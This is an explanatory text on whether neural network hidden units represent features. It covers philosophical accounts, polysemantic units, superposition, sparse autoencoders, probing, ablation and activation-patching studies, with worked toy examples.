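Ramsey accepts that maps represent things, so another way to answer him is to show that hidden layers contain something like maps. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie argue this way in *How do Connectionist Networks Compute*. The resemblance they describe is in how the patterns relate to each other, so a pattern for red doesn't have to be red. Patterns for similar things are closer together than patterns for different things.

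The activations of a layer can be treated as coordinates, so that each pattern is a point and any two patterns have a distance between them. Suppose that a layer with two hidden units gives red the pattern (0.9, 0.1), orange (0.8, 0.2) and blue (0.1, 0.9). A layer in another network has three units and gives red (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), orange (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and blue (0.9, 0.1, 0.8). The distances in these made-up examples are:

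| Pair | Two hidden units | Three hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Orange and blue | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Red and blue | 1.13 | 1.16 |

No unit in one layer corresponds to a unit in the other, but both layers put orange near red and far from blue, as people do. Such similarity also bears on the claim by Ramsey and colleagues that networks storing the same fact have nothing in common that a network researcher could describe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found that networks with different structures, trained on the same task, developed very similar arrangements of patterns. Shea suggested in 2007 that clusters of patterns, rather than single units or activations, are the vehicles of content in such networks. If so, Networks A and B might share vehicles even though their weights differ throughout, and nobody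 can tell from the weights alone whether they do.

Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, tested the idea on a wider range of networks than earlier philosophers had used. Networks that sorted colours developed consistent arrangements, which matched the structure of human colour judgements. The arrangements in networks that recognised faces could vary from one network to the next, and seemed to reflect artificial relations instead of the similarities people see between faces. So resemblance gives fairly stable contents for colour, where the task has a strong structure, and much less stable ones for faces.

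Resemblance also may not be enough for content. Sprevak points out that resemblance goes both ways, but a country doesn't represent its map. Things can also resemble each other when neither represents the other, as when the letters of a car's registration have the same structure as the letters of a dog's name. And a crude map of the United Kingdom still represents the country even where it gets the shape wrong. A defender can add that the network must make use of the resemblance, which would exclude the car's registration but brings the account close to Shea's. In any case, the reply doesn't give single units content of their own, because the point for orange resembles nothing until the other colours are there to compare it with.

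The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further problem with comparing networks, raised by Francisco Calvo Garzón. Two people know very different things about their grandmothers. If everything a person knows helps to place the pattern for "grandmother", the two people's patterns may not be similar at all. The same problem would arise for networks trained on different facts about the same animals.

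### Do large trained networks qualify?

Poldrack, a neuroscientist, argues that networks trained to recognise objects in photographs meet Ramsey's job description. He agrees that responding reliably to something is not enough to represent it. Cells in the pancreas respond to blood sugar with electrical activity much like that of neurons, but few philosophers would say that they represent it the way a brain represents what it thinks about.

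Poldrack argues mainly from what such a network has to achieve. A grey-scale photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, so there are far more possible images of that size than atoms in the universe. A network with tens of millions of weights can't have memorised a response to each. It succeeds because the images that occur in the world are a tiny, highly structured fraction of the possible ones, and its layers match that structure, combining edges into parts and parts into objects. In monkeys, the early layers of such a network best predict activity in early visual regions, and later layers best predict activity in later ones. Poldrack concludes that any system that behaves intelligently must contain representations of this kind.

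This contradicts Ramsey's claim that hidden units only respond and relay. But it proves less than Poldrack claims. It shows that a successful network must be built to fit the world, and not everything that fits the world represents it. A fish's body fits the way water flows, which explains why the fish swims well, but the body doesn't represent water. Some of the fit in Poldrack's networks is there before they learn anything, because they are designed to apply the same small filter across the whole image. The similarity to monkey brains shows that both systems solved the problem in a similar way, but it doesn't support the claim that the networks represent anything unless we already think that the brains do.

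Poldrack also argues from two traits that philosophers often require of representations. One is that a representation can do its work when the thing it represents is absent. When researchers used light to stimulate neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, the mouse behaved as if it had seen something. Poldrack counts this as the neurons acting without their usual cause. But the firing pin also meets that standard, since anyone can strike it without pulling the trigger. The argument would be stronger if the system itself activated the state in the object's absence, for instance to plan a route.

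The other trait is the possibility of error. A change too slight for people to notice can lead a network to classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Poldrack argues that this is clearly an error, rather than a correct response to "gibbons or altered pandas", because we know exactly what the network was trained to do. That seems right for the output unit, which the trainers labelled "gibbon". But they set no such standard for the hidden units, and one of them might have responded to the altered fur as it always does to that texture. We need evidence about a particular hidden unit to tell whether it can be mistaken.

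### Knowledge of a rule without a stored rule

In the 1980s, the philosopher Martin Davies developed an idea of Gareth Evans's into a middle position. On this view, a network's weights contain no sentence-like facts, but something that isn't stored as a fact can still be more than a disposition.

Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 simple sentences. One speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately and has 100 states, one per sentence. Another has 20 states, one per word. Both understand the same sentences, so their dispositions are the same. But if the second speaker forgets a name, they stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it, because all ten depended on the same state. Davies proposed that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when one state causally explains all the steps that fit the rule, even if the rule isn't written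 down anywhere in the system.

The compiled procedure that marks every new human being as mortal easily qualifies as tacit knowledge that human beings are mortal, because the same state produces the conclusions about Socrates and about everyone else. This is true even though no other process can read that state.

A network can come close to having tacit knowledge of a rule. In the holiday network, H1 and its connection to the output might be tacit knowledge of the rule "if there is neither nature nor flying, the person dislikes it". Eight of the 32 possible holidays fall under the rule. The network predicts "dislikes" for seven of them, and H1 helps to produce all seven predictions. The exception is a holiday that offers only culture, for which the output is 0.70. Four of the seven are hot, and for those H2 is also enough on its own. So H1 is roughly a common cause of the predictions, and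 the predictions roughly follow the rule. Davies similarly concluded that descriptions of networks' tacit knowledge are only approximately true. He didn't regard this as harmless, and Egan lists him among the philosophers who argued that the success of such networks would threaten our ordinary picture of ourselves as thinkers.

Davies meant the proposal to cover only steps that lead from one state with content to another. This restriction excludes the coin sorter, in which a single slot is responsible for the correct sorting of every coin of one size, because a coin rolling down a track is not a state with content. The holiday network meets the restriction because people have given its inputs and output their meanings. In a network with dozens of layers, however, most steps lead from one hidden layer to the next. Before crediting the weights between those layers with tacit knowledge of a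 rule, one would have to establish what the hidden states on either side represent.

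## One unit, several meanings: polysemantic units and superposition

Hidden states would be much easier to interpret if each unit kept one meaning across all inputs, because a researcher could learn that meaning from a few examples and rely on it everywhere. Two experiments on image networks, four years apart, led to opposite conclusions about whether to look for meaning in single units at all.

A common way to label a unit is to find the images that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues examined this method in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit all had a round stroke at the bottom. The researchers then replaced the unit with a random direction, a randomly weighted combination of all the units in the layer. The top images for random directions resembled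 each other just as much, for photographs as well as digits. They concluded that meaning lies in "the space, rather than the individual units".

However, they judged the resemblance by eye, and only from the few images with the strongest activations. A trained layer tends to place similar images close together, so the images farthest along almost any direction will have something in common.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a count. They used images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the regions labelled with each concept. The score for each concept was the area the two sets of regions shared divided by the total area they covered. A unit counted as a detector if its best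 score was above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of 100 pixels each pass if they share only eight (8 ÷ 192 = 0.042).

The researchers then rotated a layer of 256 units in AlexNet, an image network they had trained to recognise kinds of places. Each new unit was a weighted combination of all the old ones. The next layer could undo the rotation, so the network's answers stayed the same, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that a full rotation also significantly reduced the count in two other versions of AlexNet. Single units therefore matched human concepts much more often than random directions did, though random directions still matched some.

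### Why a unit's own axis can be special

Training can favour single units because the activation function acts on each unit separately. A layer of two units can be drawn as a plane, with one unit's activation along each axis. ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the plane by 45 degrees, the same point becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The result therefore depends on the directions of the axes. Bau and colleagues could rotate their layer without changing the network's answers only because they rotated it after the activation function had been applied.

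*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls such special axes a privileged basis. The units inside a transformer's feedforward layers have one. No function acts one by one on the axes of the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream therefore has no privileged basis, and it makes little sense to ask what a single number in it means.

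Language models provide some evidence that the special axes matter. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for small sets of units that let Llama 3.1 8B make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are", while all the other units stayed fixed at their average activations. About 200 units in the feedforward layers were enough for nearly normal performance. In one comparison, they needed sets about 100 times larger when they instead used those layers' outputs, which have passed through another set of weights and have no special axes. They suspect the axes explain the difference.

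### Units that respond to unrelated things

Special axes make a unit more likely to specialise, but they don't guarantee it. A polysemantic unit responds strongly to several unrelated things, whereas a monosemantic one responds to a single kind of thing. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in 2024 in ResNet50, another image network. One unit near the output responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. A third responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

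*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) describes a unit for which the image patches that activated it most strongly formed two visually distinct groups, with about 54% in one and 44% in the other. Most units that split this way had two or three groups. How distinct the groups seemed also depended on the language model used to compare them, so the measurements partly reflected that model's own concepts.

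A single label can hide this variety. OpenAI had labelled one unit in the language model GPT-2 XL as "possibly monosemantic". In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the unit's activations, instead of only the very strongest. They sorted the excerpts into five groups and had another language model describe each group. The descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the words "a" and "an" before certain nouns. The method always produces five groups, so the evidence for several meanings is how much the descriptions differ, not the number of groups.

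*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses a stricter definition, under which a unit is polysemantic only if changing its activation also affects the model's behaviour in connection with each of the concepts that activate it. Even a varied list of inputs that activate the unit isn't enough to show this.

### Storing three features in two units

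One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in the sense of more features than units. It is easiest to see with three features, A, B and C, and two hidden units. Give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The hidden activations are the sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

unit 1 = A − 0.5·B − 0.5·C

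unit 2 = 0.87·B − 0.87·C

To recover a feature, the next layer multiplies each hidden activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products and applies ReLU. For B, this gives ReLU(−0.5 × unit 1 + 0.87 × unit 2). When only A is present, the totals before ReLU are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. ReLU turns the negative totals into 0, so the layer recovers the features exactly.

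| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Recovered A | Recovered B | Recovered C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B and C | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two features are active at once, they interfere, and each is recovered at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out, and the result is the same as if none were.

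Unit 1 responds to all three features, positively to A and negatively to B and C. Unit 2 ignores A, but only because A lies along unit 1's axis. If we turn all three directions by 15 degrees, both units respond to every feature. No rotation can give each feature its own axis, because there are three features and only two axes. The hidden units in this example have no activation function, so nothing favors their axes over other directions. A ReLU on them would set negative activations to zero, and the network would need to arrange the features differently.

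Whether sharing units reduces error depends on how often features occur together. Suppose that each feature is fully present with probability p and otherwise absent, independently of the others. The shared arrangement then has an average squared error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If the network instead gave A and B a unit each and always output p for C, the error would be p − p². The two errors are equal when p is one third. Sharing produces more than twice the error when p is one half (0.56 against 0.25), but less than a fifth of the error when p is one tenth (0.017 against 0.09).

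Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer hidden units and then reconstruct the list. Each feature was 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training determined how the hidden units represented the features by reducing the sum of the squared errors, each weighted by the feature's importance.

With five features and two hidden units, the outcome depended on how often the features were 0. When they were never 0, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were 0 in 80% of cases, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are only 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength adds 0.31 to the total for each neighbour, which ReLU alone doesn't remove. A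 negative bias can push this total below 0, but it also lowers the output for the feature that is present. Networks without the final ReLU never stored more features than they had hidden units.

With two features and one hidden unit, a slight change in how rare or important the features were could abruptly switch the best solution from ignoring the second feature to sharing the unit, or to giving the second feature the unit to itself. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that toy networks with 1,000 features stored the more frequent features better, and that most features were either almost fully stored or almost absent. The amount of superposition also changed with weight decay, the gradual shrinking of weights that Hinton used in the family-tree network. Whether a unit represents one feature or several can therefore depend on a training setting unrelated to the subject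 matter.

In all these networks, the experimenters decided what the features were. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. It is mathematically plausible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. Superposition would also produce polysemantic units, but Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that these can arise even when there are enough units for every feature.

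### How a sparse autoencoder looks for directions

If features are directions that overlap, a researcher could try to recover the directions and label those instead of the units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that does this for one layer of the first. The standard version works as follows:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the first network and record the layer's activations for each token, as a list of numbers h.
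2. An encoder turns h into a longer list z, often four to eight times as long, with the formula z = ReLU(W·h + b).
3. A dictionary holds one direction for each entry of z. The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, ĥ = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + …
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to reduce the loss:

   loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z1| + |z2| + …)

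5. Researchers collect the texts for which an entry of z is highest, and give the entry a label that fits them.

The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises large entries, which pushes most of them to 0, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The directions in the dictionary are normally fixed at length 1. Otherwise, training could avoid the penalty by making every entry tiny and every direction long, without using fewer entries.

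In the three-feature example, feature B alone produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that held only the units' own axes, in both directions, would need entries of 0.5 and 0.87, which total 1.37, while one that contained B's direction would need a single entry of 1. The penalty is therefore lower when the dictionary uses B's direction instead of the units' axes.

But it can also favour the wrong directions. When A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary of A, B and C reproduces them with two entries of 1, for a total of 2. An extra direction for "A and B together" would reproduce them with one entry of 1. If the two features often occur together, training can favour adding this direction. This is one of several reasons to doubt that sparse autoencoders find a unique set of features.

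Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from large language models, and many of these features are much easier to label than single units. The claim "this unit means X" then becomes "this direction means X". But each entry of z is the activation of a hidden unit in the autoencoder, and its label comes from the inputs that activate it most, so the doubts about labelling units apply to the entries too. Barez and colleagues describe an entry that seems to mean "starts with S" but stays at 0 for the word "short", because a more specific entry for "short" activates and represents that information instead.

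### Does a mixed unit have a meaning?

We can give any unit a fixed meaning by listing everything that activates it, as with the long label for H1, and extending the list whenever something new does. The unit that responds to lipstick and wild boars would then mean "lipstick or wild boar" for every input. This label is informative about the network only if later units treat lipstick and wild boars alike.

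If superposition is the reason a unit responds to several features, the unit has no fixed meaning. In the three-feature example, unit 1 can have an activation of 0.5 when A and B are active together or when A and C are, and the next layer needs unit 2's activation to distinguish the two cases. Unit 1's activation is like a town's longitude, which narrows down the possible towns but doesn't identify one. On this view, the unit helps represent several features but has no meaning of its own, and only the directions have meanings.

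A unit that looks mixed might also track a single property that we overlook or have no word for. Clock faces and combination locks both have a round dial with marks around the edge, so the unit that responds to them may be less mixed than it looks, although the tall birds still don't fit. Such a property should help us predict which new images will activate the unit. If the property is "round dial", pictures of compasses and pressure gauges should activate it too, which we couldn't predict from a mere list of the things it responds to. Barez and colleagues define a concept in a way that doesn't require it to have a natural human description, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that people may have to coin new words for some of what they find inside models.

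The inputs that activate a polysemantic unit sometimes share an ordinary property. For example, a unit that is active for both lenders and riversides may just be responding to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this with 407 ambiguous words in nine language models of up to 70 billion parameters. Activations consistently overlapped more for one word used in two senses than for two words with the same meaning.

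But this explains only some of the mixed units. Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard measure of polysemanticity for the effect of shared words and, by a deliberately cautious count, reclassified about 10% of the GPT-2 units it had flagged. The rest may respond to unrelated things.

The problem also affects sparse autoencoders. Between 18% and 36% of the dictionary entries that were active for ambiguous words did not distinguish the two senses, and a dictionary four times as large did hardly any better. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that each such entry has one meaning, a word form, and is not a compressed mixture. Their most striking example doesn't support this very well, because the entry responds to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and is active for nearly half of all inputs. It may ignore the senses of these words, but it responds to too many of them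 to represent the form of any one.

### How common mixed units are today

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, call polysemanticity widespread in large language models. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for units that recur in independently trained models, studying language models with up to 30 billion parameters and image models with up to 5 billion. They ran the same inputs through two models and kept pairs of units whose activations were each other's closest match.

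Larger models had more of these shared units, but their number grew only as the total number of units to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many units has about ten times as many shared ones, so the proportion that are shared is about a fifth as large. The shared units also became more selective as models grew, while the others did not. For image models, the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether the 20 images that most strongly activated a unit showed a single coherent feature. As models grew, the proportion that passed rose among the shared units and fell among the rest.

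One unit in a language model, which recurred in a separately trained model, picked out JavaScript from a mixture of programming languages almost perfectly. It scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that it found all the JavaScript and nothing else. Another unit that responded to JavaScript but did not recur in the other model scored 0.09, little better than random selection. Some units therefore keep a specific meaning, even across separately trained models.

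These results are evidence against the idea that mixed units will disappear in large enough networks. Elhage and colleagues had tentatively defined a feature as a property that would reliably have its own unit in a sufficiently large network, and admitted that this was slightly circular. In the models that Dravid and colleagues studied, larger models had more clean units, but the number of mixed units grew faster. Depth doesn't seem to help either, since Kopf and colleagues found no consistent trend in polysemanticity from early to late layers. The language models in these studies are older than today's leading ones, which may differ.

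### Features that are not single directions

Looking for meanings in directions instead of units also assumes that every feature is a single direction. A network might instead place the days of the week around a circle, so that Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. Specifying a position on the circle takes two directions, and neither represents a particular day. A sparse autoencoder could still approximate the circle with a separate entry for each day, but the list of entries would not show that the days form a cycle.

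In their survey, Barez and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2026 with evidence against the view that all features are single directions. The evidence includes features spread over several interacting groups of directions, and calculations that depend on nonlinear transformations. Some researchers doubt that features always exist as separate items, and think they may emerge from how a network's parts interact. Barez and colleagues treat single directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They also warn against concluding too much from a success. For example, researchers have found a direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request, but the model may also represent refusal in ways they have not found.

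## What examples, probes and interventions show about a unit's meaning

Researchers found the direction that controls refusal by changing a model's activations and observing the effect on its behavior. Many labels for units and dictionary entries rest on weaker evidence, often just a few inputs that activate the unit or entry. Joshi and colleagues classify such evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The first rung, observation, shows what occurs together. The second, intervention, shows what happens when someone changes something. The third, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. Evidence from one rung supports a claim on a higher rung only with further assumptions.

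### Labels written from examples

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021) ran sentences from four collections of text through Google's language model BERT and examined the ten in each collection that most activated a given unit. For unit 221, the top sentences from Quora asked what a song means. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, such as a stadium plan or an air battle. In those from novels, people took documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. Someone who saw only one of these three collections could have labelled the unit with confidence, but the three labels would have had little in common.

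Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were chosen at random or because they most strongly activated a unit or a random direction in BERT. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for units, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, a unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text. Similar inputs probably lie close together in BERT's activation space, as in Szegedy and colleagues' image networks, which gives almost any direction a pattern. Each collection also occupies its own region of that space, so the pattern changes from one collection to the next.

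This result is weaker evidence against fixed meanings in hidden units than it seems, because the 768 numbers in this study are the output of BERT's last layer, not the units inside its feedforward layers. BERT doesn't apply an activation function to each number separately, so there was little reason to expect any single number to be more meaningful than a combination of them. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that units which promote one particular next word may avoid the illusion, especially if researchers test them on varied text. But it acknowledges that the problem could still arise for a unit that is most active in only one kind of text.

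A written label can also fail on the kind of text it came from. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write labels for about 300,000 units of GPT-2 XL, and scored each label by how well GPT-4 could predict the unit's activations from it. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 labels from the best-scoring 0.6%. They collected phrases that fit each label and phrases that activated the unit. Only 64% of the fitting phrases activated the unit, and only 50% of the activating phrases fit the label. A unit labeled "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" in one sentence but not for "Thursday" in another, and it was active in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentions no day. Labels paired with random units scored zero, so the original labels did carry some information about their units.

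OpenAI's scores did not reflect these errors because each was based on only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit responds to "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of revealing the mistake. Other labels are too vague to test properly. One is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should count. More than 30% of the labels contain the vague phrase "related to".

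These labels date from 2023, and newer methods, such as the one by Kopf and colleagues, give each unit several descriptions. The scoring problem remains, though. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which automatic scores could be high even for random structure. A label that passes a test like Huang's is evidence about which other inputs will activate the unit, at least in similar text, but not about what effects the activation has afterwards.

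### Probes and the information they find

With a probe, researchers start from a property instead of a unit. They record a layer's activations for many inputs, label which inputs have the property, and train a small model, the probe, to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe does well on new inputs, the activations carry information about the property. But the result also depends on the probe and its training data, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out.

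A powerful enough probe can find almost any property in a unit's values. H1 in the holiday network takes a different value for each of the 32 holidays, although some values are very close, such as 0.983 for music alone and 0.984 for heat alone. A probe with a large lookup table could therefore work out any fact about the holiday from H1, including whether it has an odd number of the five features, but this wouldn't show that H1 represents oddness.

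Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect such probes. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of these tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. The random assignments have no connection with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag.

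| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (weighted sums only) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real grammatical tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is nearly as accurate on random tags, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. The control also complicates comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between its accuracy on real and random tags was larger on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points).

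Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task can be trivial and unlike natural language, because a word's random tag never changes, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes learned the random tags much less well from a model with random weights than from a trained one, so a score on the control task depends on the network's activations as well as the probe's ability to memorise.

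Even a perfect control would not show that the network uses the information a probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes reliably recovered a linguistic property from the activations of models that could not use it for their task. Similarly, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that a network forms a representation from the claim that the network uses it, and a successful probe supports only the first.

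### Removing and swapping activations

Researchers test whether a network uses an activation by changing it and running the rest of the calculation. In an ablation, they replace the activation with zero or its average. In a swap, also called activation patching or an interchange intervention, they replace it with its value for another input. The table shows both in the small holiday network, starting from a holiday with none of the five features. H2 stays at 0.01 throughout.

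| Value given to H1 | Where the value comes from | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | No change | 0.06 |
| 0 | Ablation with zero | 0.99 |
| 0.33 | Ablation with H1's average over the 32 holidays | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | Swap with a holiday that offers only nature | 0.99 |
| 0.41 | Swap with a holiday that offers only culture | 0.70 |

The ablations show that the network predicts "dislikes" here because of H1, but not what H1 stands for. The swap with the nature holiday fits the label "neither nature nor flying", because the network now predicts as if the holiday had nature. The swap with the culture holiday counts against the label. Neither holiday has nature or a flight, so exchanging their H1 values should make no difference, yet the prediction changes from "dislikes" to "likes". A swap can therefore refute a label that looks only imprecise when we just list the inputs that activate the unit.

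Huang and colleagues applied the same test to OpenAI's labels. If a unit represents the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", then replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The researchers swapped the activations of groups of units whose labels mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, in tasks such as naming a capital or changing the tense of a verb. On most tasks, these swaps had the intended effect about as rarely as swaps of randomly chosen units. Numbers were an exception, but even there, selecting units by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words worked far better.

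They also found no task in which swapping a single unit was enough. This result covers only one model from 2019 and a few tasks, and the model's units could still have meanings, since hundreds of them may carry the same information. Arora and colleagues more recently found that about 200 units were enough for verb agreement, which also points to small groups of units.

### Selective units and important units

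Removing units from a network can test whether those with clear meanings matter more to its performance. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues compared how selectively units in image networks responded to one class of image with how much accuracy the networks lost without them. Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. But in the small logic network of Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, removing the more local units did more damage.

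Later work is consistent with the finding but limits what can be concluded from it. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dipani and Ratan Murty that also found selectivity to be a poor predictor of importance. They also cite experiments from 2018 and 2020 in which Bau and colleagues changed a network's behaviour by manipulating units with a recognisable meaning. These results are compatible, partly because overall accuracy is insensitive to damage confined to a few classes. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, losing a unit essential for recognising one of them would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points if the other classes were unaffected.

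Ablation can also underestimate a unit's contribution, as in the example of the holiday that offers only heat, where either hidden unit is enough on its own. Large models can compensate more actively. Hu and colleagues describe 2024 work in which later parts of a language model partly made up for the loss of an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The amount of compensation varied with the input.

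Ablation can also overestimate a unit's importance. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but the bird soon recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues infer from this that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits the region feeds. Ablation may likewise create activations that the network never normally produces, in which case the damage partly reflects how later layers handle unfamiliar input.

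### Interventions that succeed through the wrong route

Researchers often swap the value along a direction instead of a single unit's activation. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can change the network's output as expected even if the network never uses that direction to carry the feature. They called this an interpretability illusion.

An intervention can make it look as if a network uses a direction in its activations when it doesn't. Suppose a network has two hidden units. Unit A is 1 when a feature is present and 0 otherwise, but its outgoing weight is zero. Unit B has an outgoing weight of 1, but its activation is 0 for every input. The feature therefore has no effect on the output. An input without the feature has activations (0, 0), and an input with it has (1, 0). If we copy the second input's position along the direction that gives A and B equal weight into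 the first, the activations become (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because unit B is now at 0.5.

A direction can combine two unrelated parts, A and B, so that it varies with the feature only because of A and affects the output only because of B. Swapping values along the whole direction can then change the output as expected, but swapping A and B separately exposes the problem, since neither swap changes the output. A single unit can't combine unrelated parts in this way, which is one advantage of testing units instead of directions. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed the argument in a 2024 reply, and the illusion doesn't imply that swaps along directions usually mislead. Still, the expected change in output is not enough evidence, because the effect also has to travel by a route that the network normally uses.

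### Harding's criteria for representation

These experiments don't settle what "represents" should mean. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three widely shared philosophical ideas into tests. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent it. Harding regards these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition.

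A successful probe shows that activations contain information about a property. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers make the activations less informative about the property and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model is given "the man with the children" and assigns a probability of 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If the model uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring both probabilities close to 50%. A switch to 99% for "was" would suggest that the intervention changed something else, such as the tense.

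Harding therefore requires an intervention to leave information about other properties roughly unchanged. Researchers can check this by training probes for those properties too, but they can't check every property. They also don't know which probe, if any, extracts information from the activations the way the rest of the network does. Harding proposes using many plausible probes, such as linear or small ones, and requiring the intervention to work for all of them. In practice, researchers can only approximate this, so the evidence for a representation comes in degrees.

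One can test for misrepresentation by correcting the activations and checking whether the model's output improves. Harding imagines a case in which BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If so, changing the activations to indicate a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. If the activations carried no information about parts of speech, BERT would be failing to represent the word's part of speech rather than misrepresenting it.

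This test gives a clearer answer to whether H1 can be wrong. For a holiday that offers only culture, H1 is 0.41 and Likes is 0.70. Suppose the person actually dislikes such a holiday. Raising H1 to 0.84, its value for a holiday with none of the features, lowers Likes to 0.06 and corrects the prediction. Under the label "neither nature nor flying", H1 would then have misrepresented the holiday by being too low, and this would explain the network's error. Someone still has to propose the label for the test, but a label does better on it if it explains the network's errors.

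Changing one piece of information without affecting the rest is harder in a single unit. H1 is one number that carries information about all five inputs, so changing what it indicates about nature also changes what it indicates about music. Harding thinks that if no intervention can separate two properties, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

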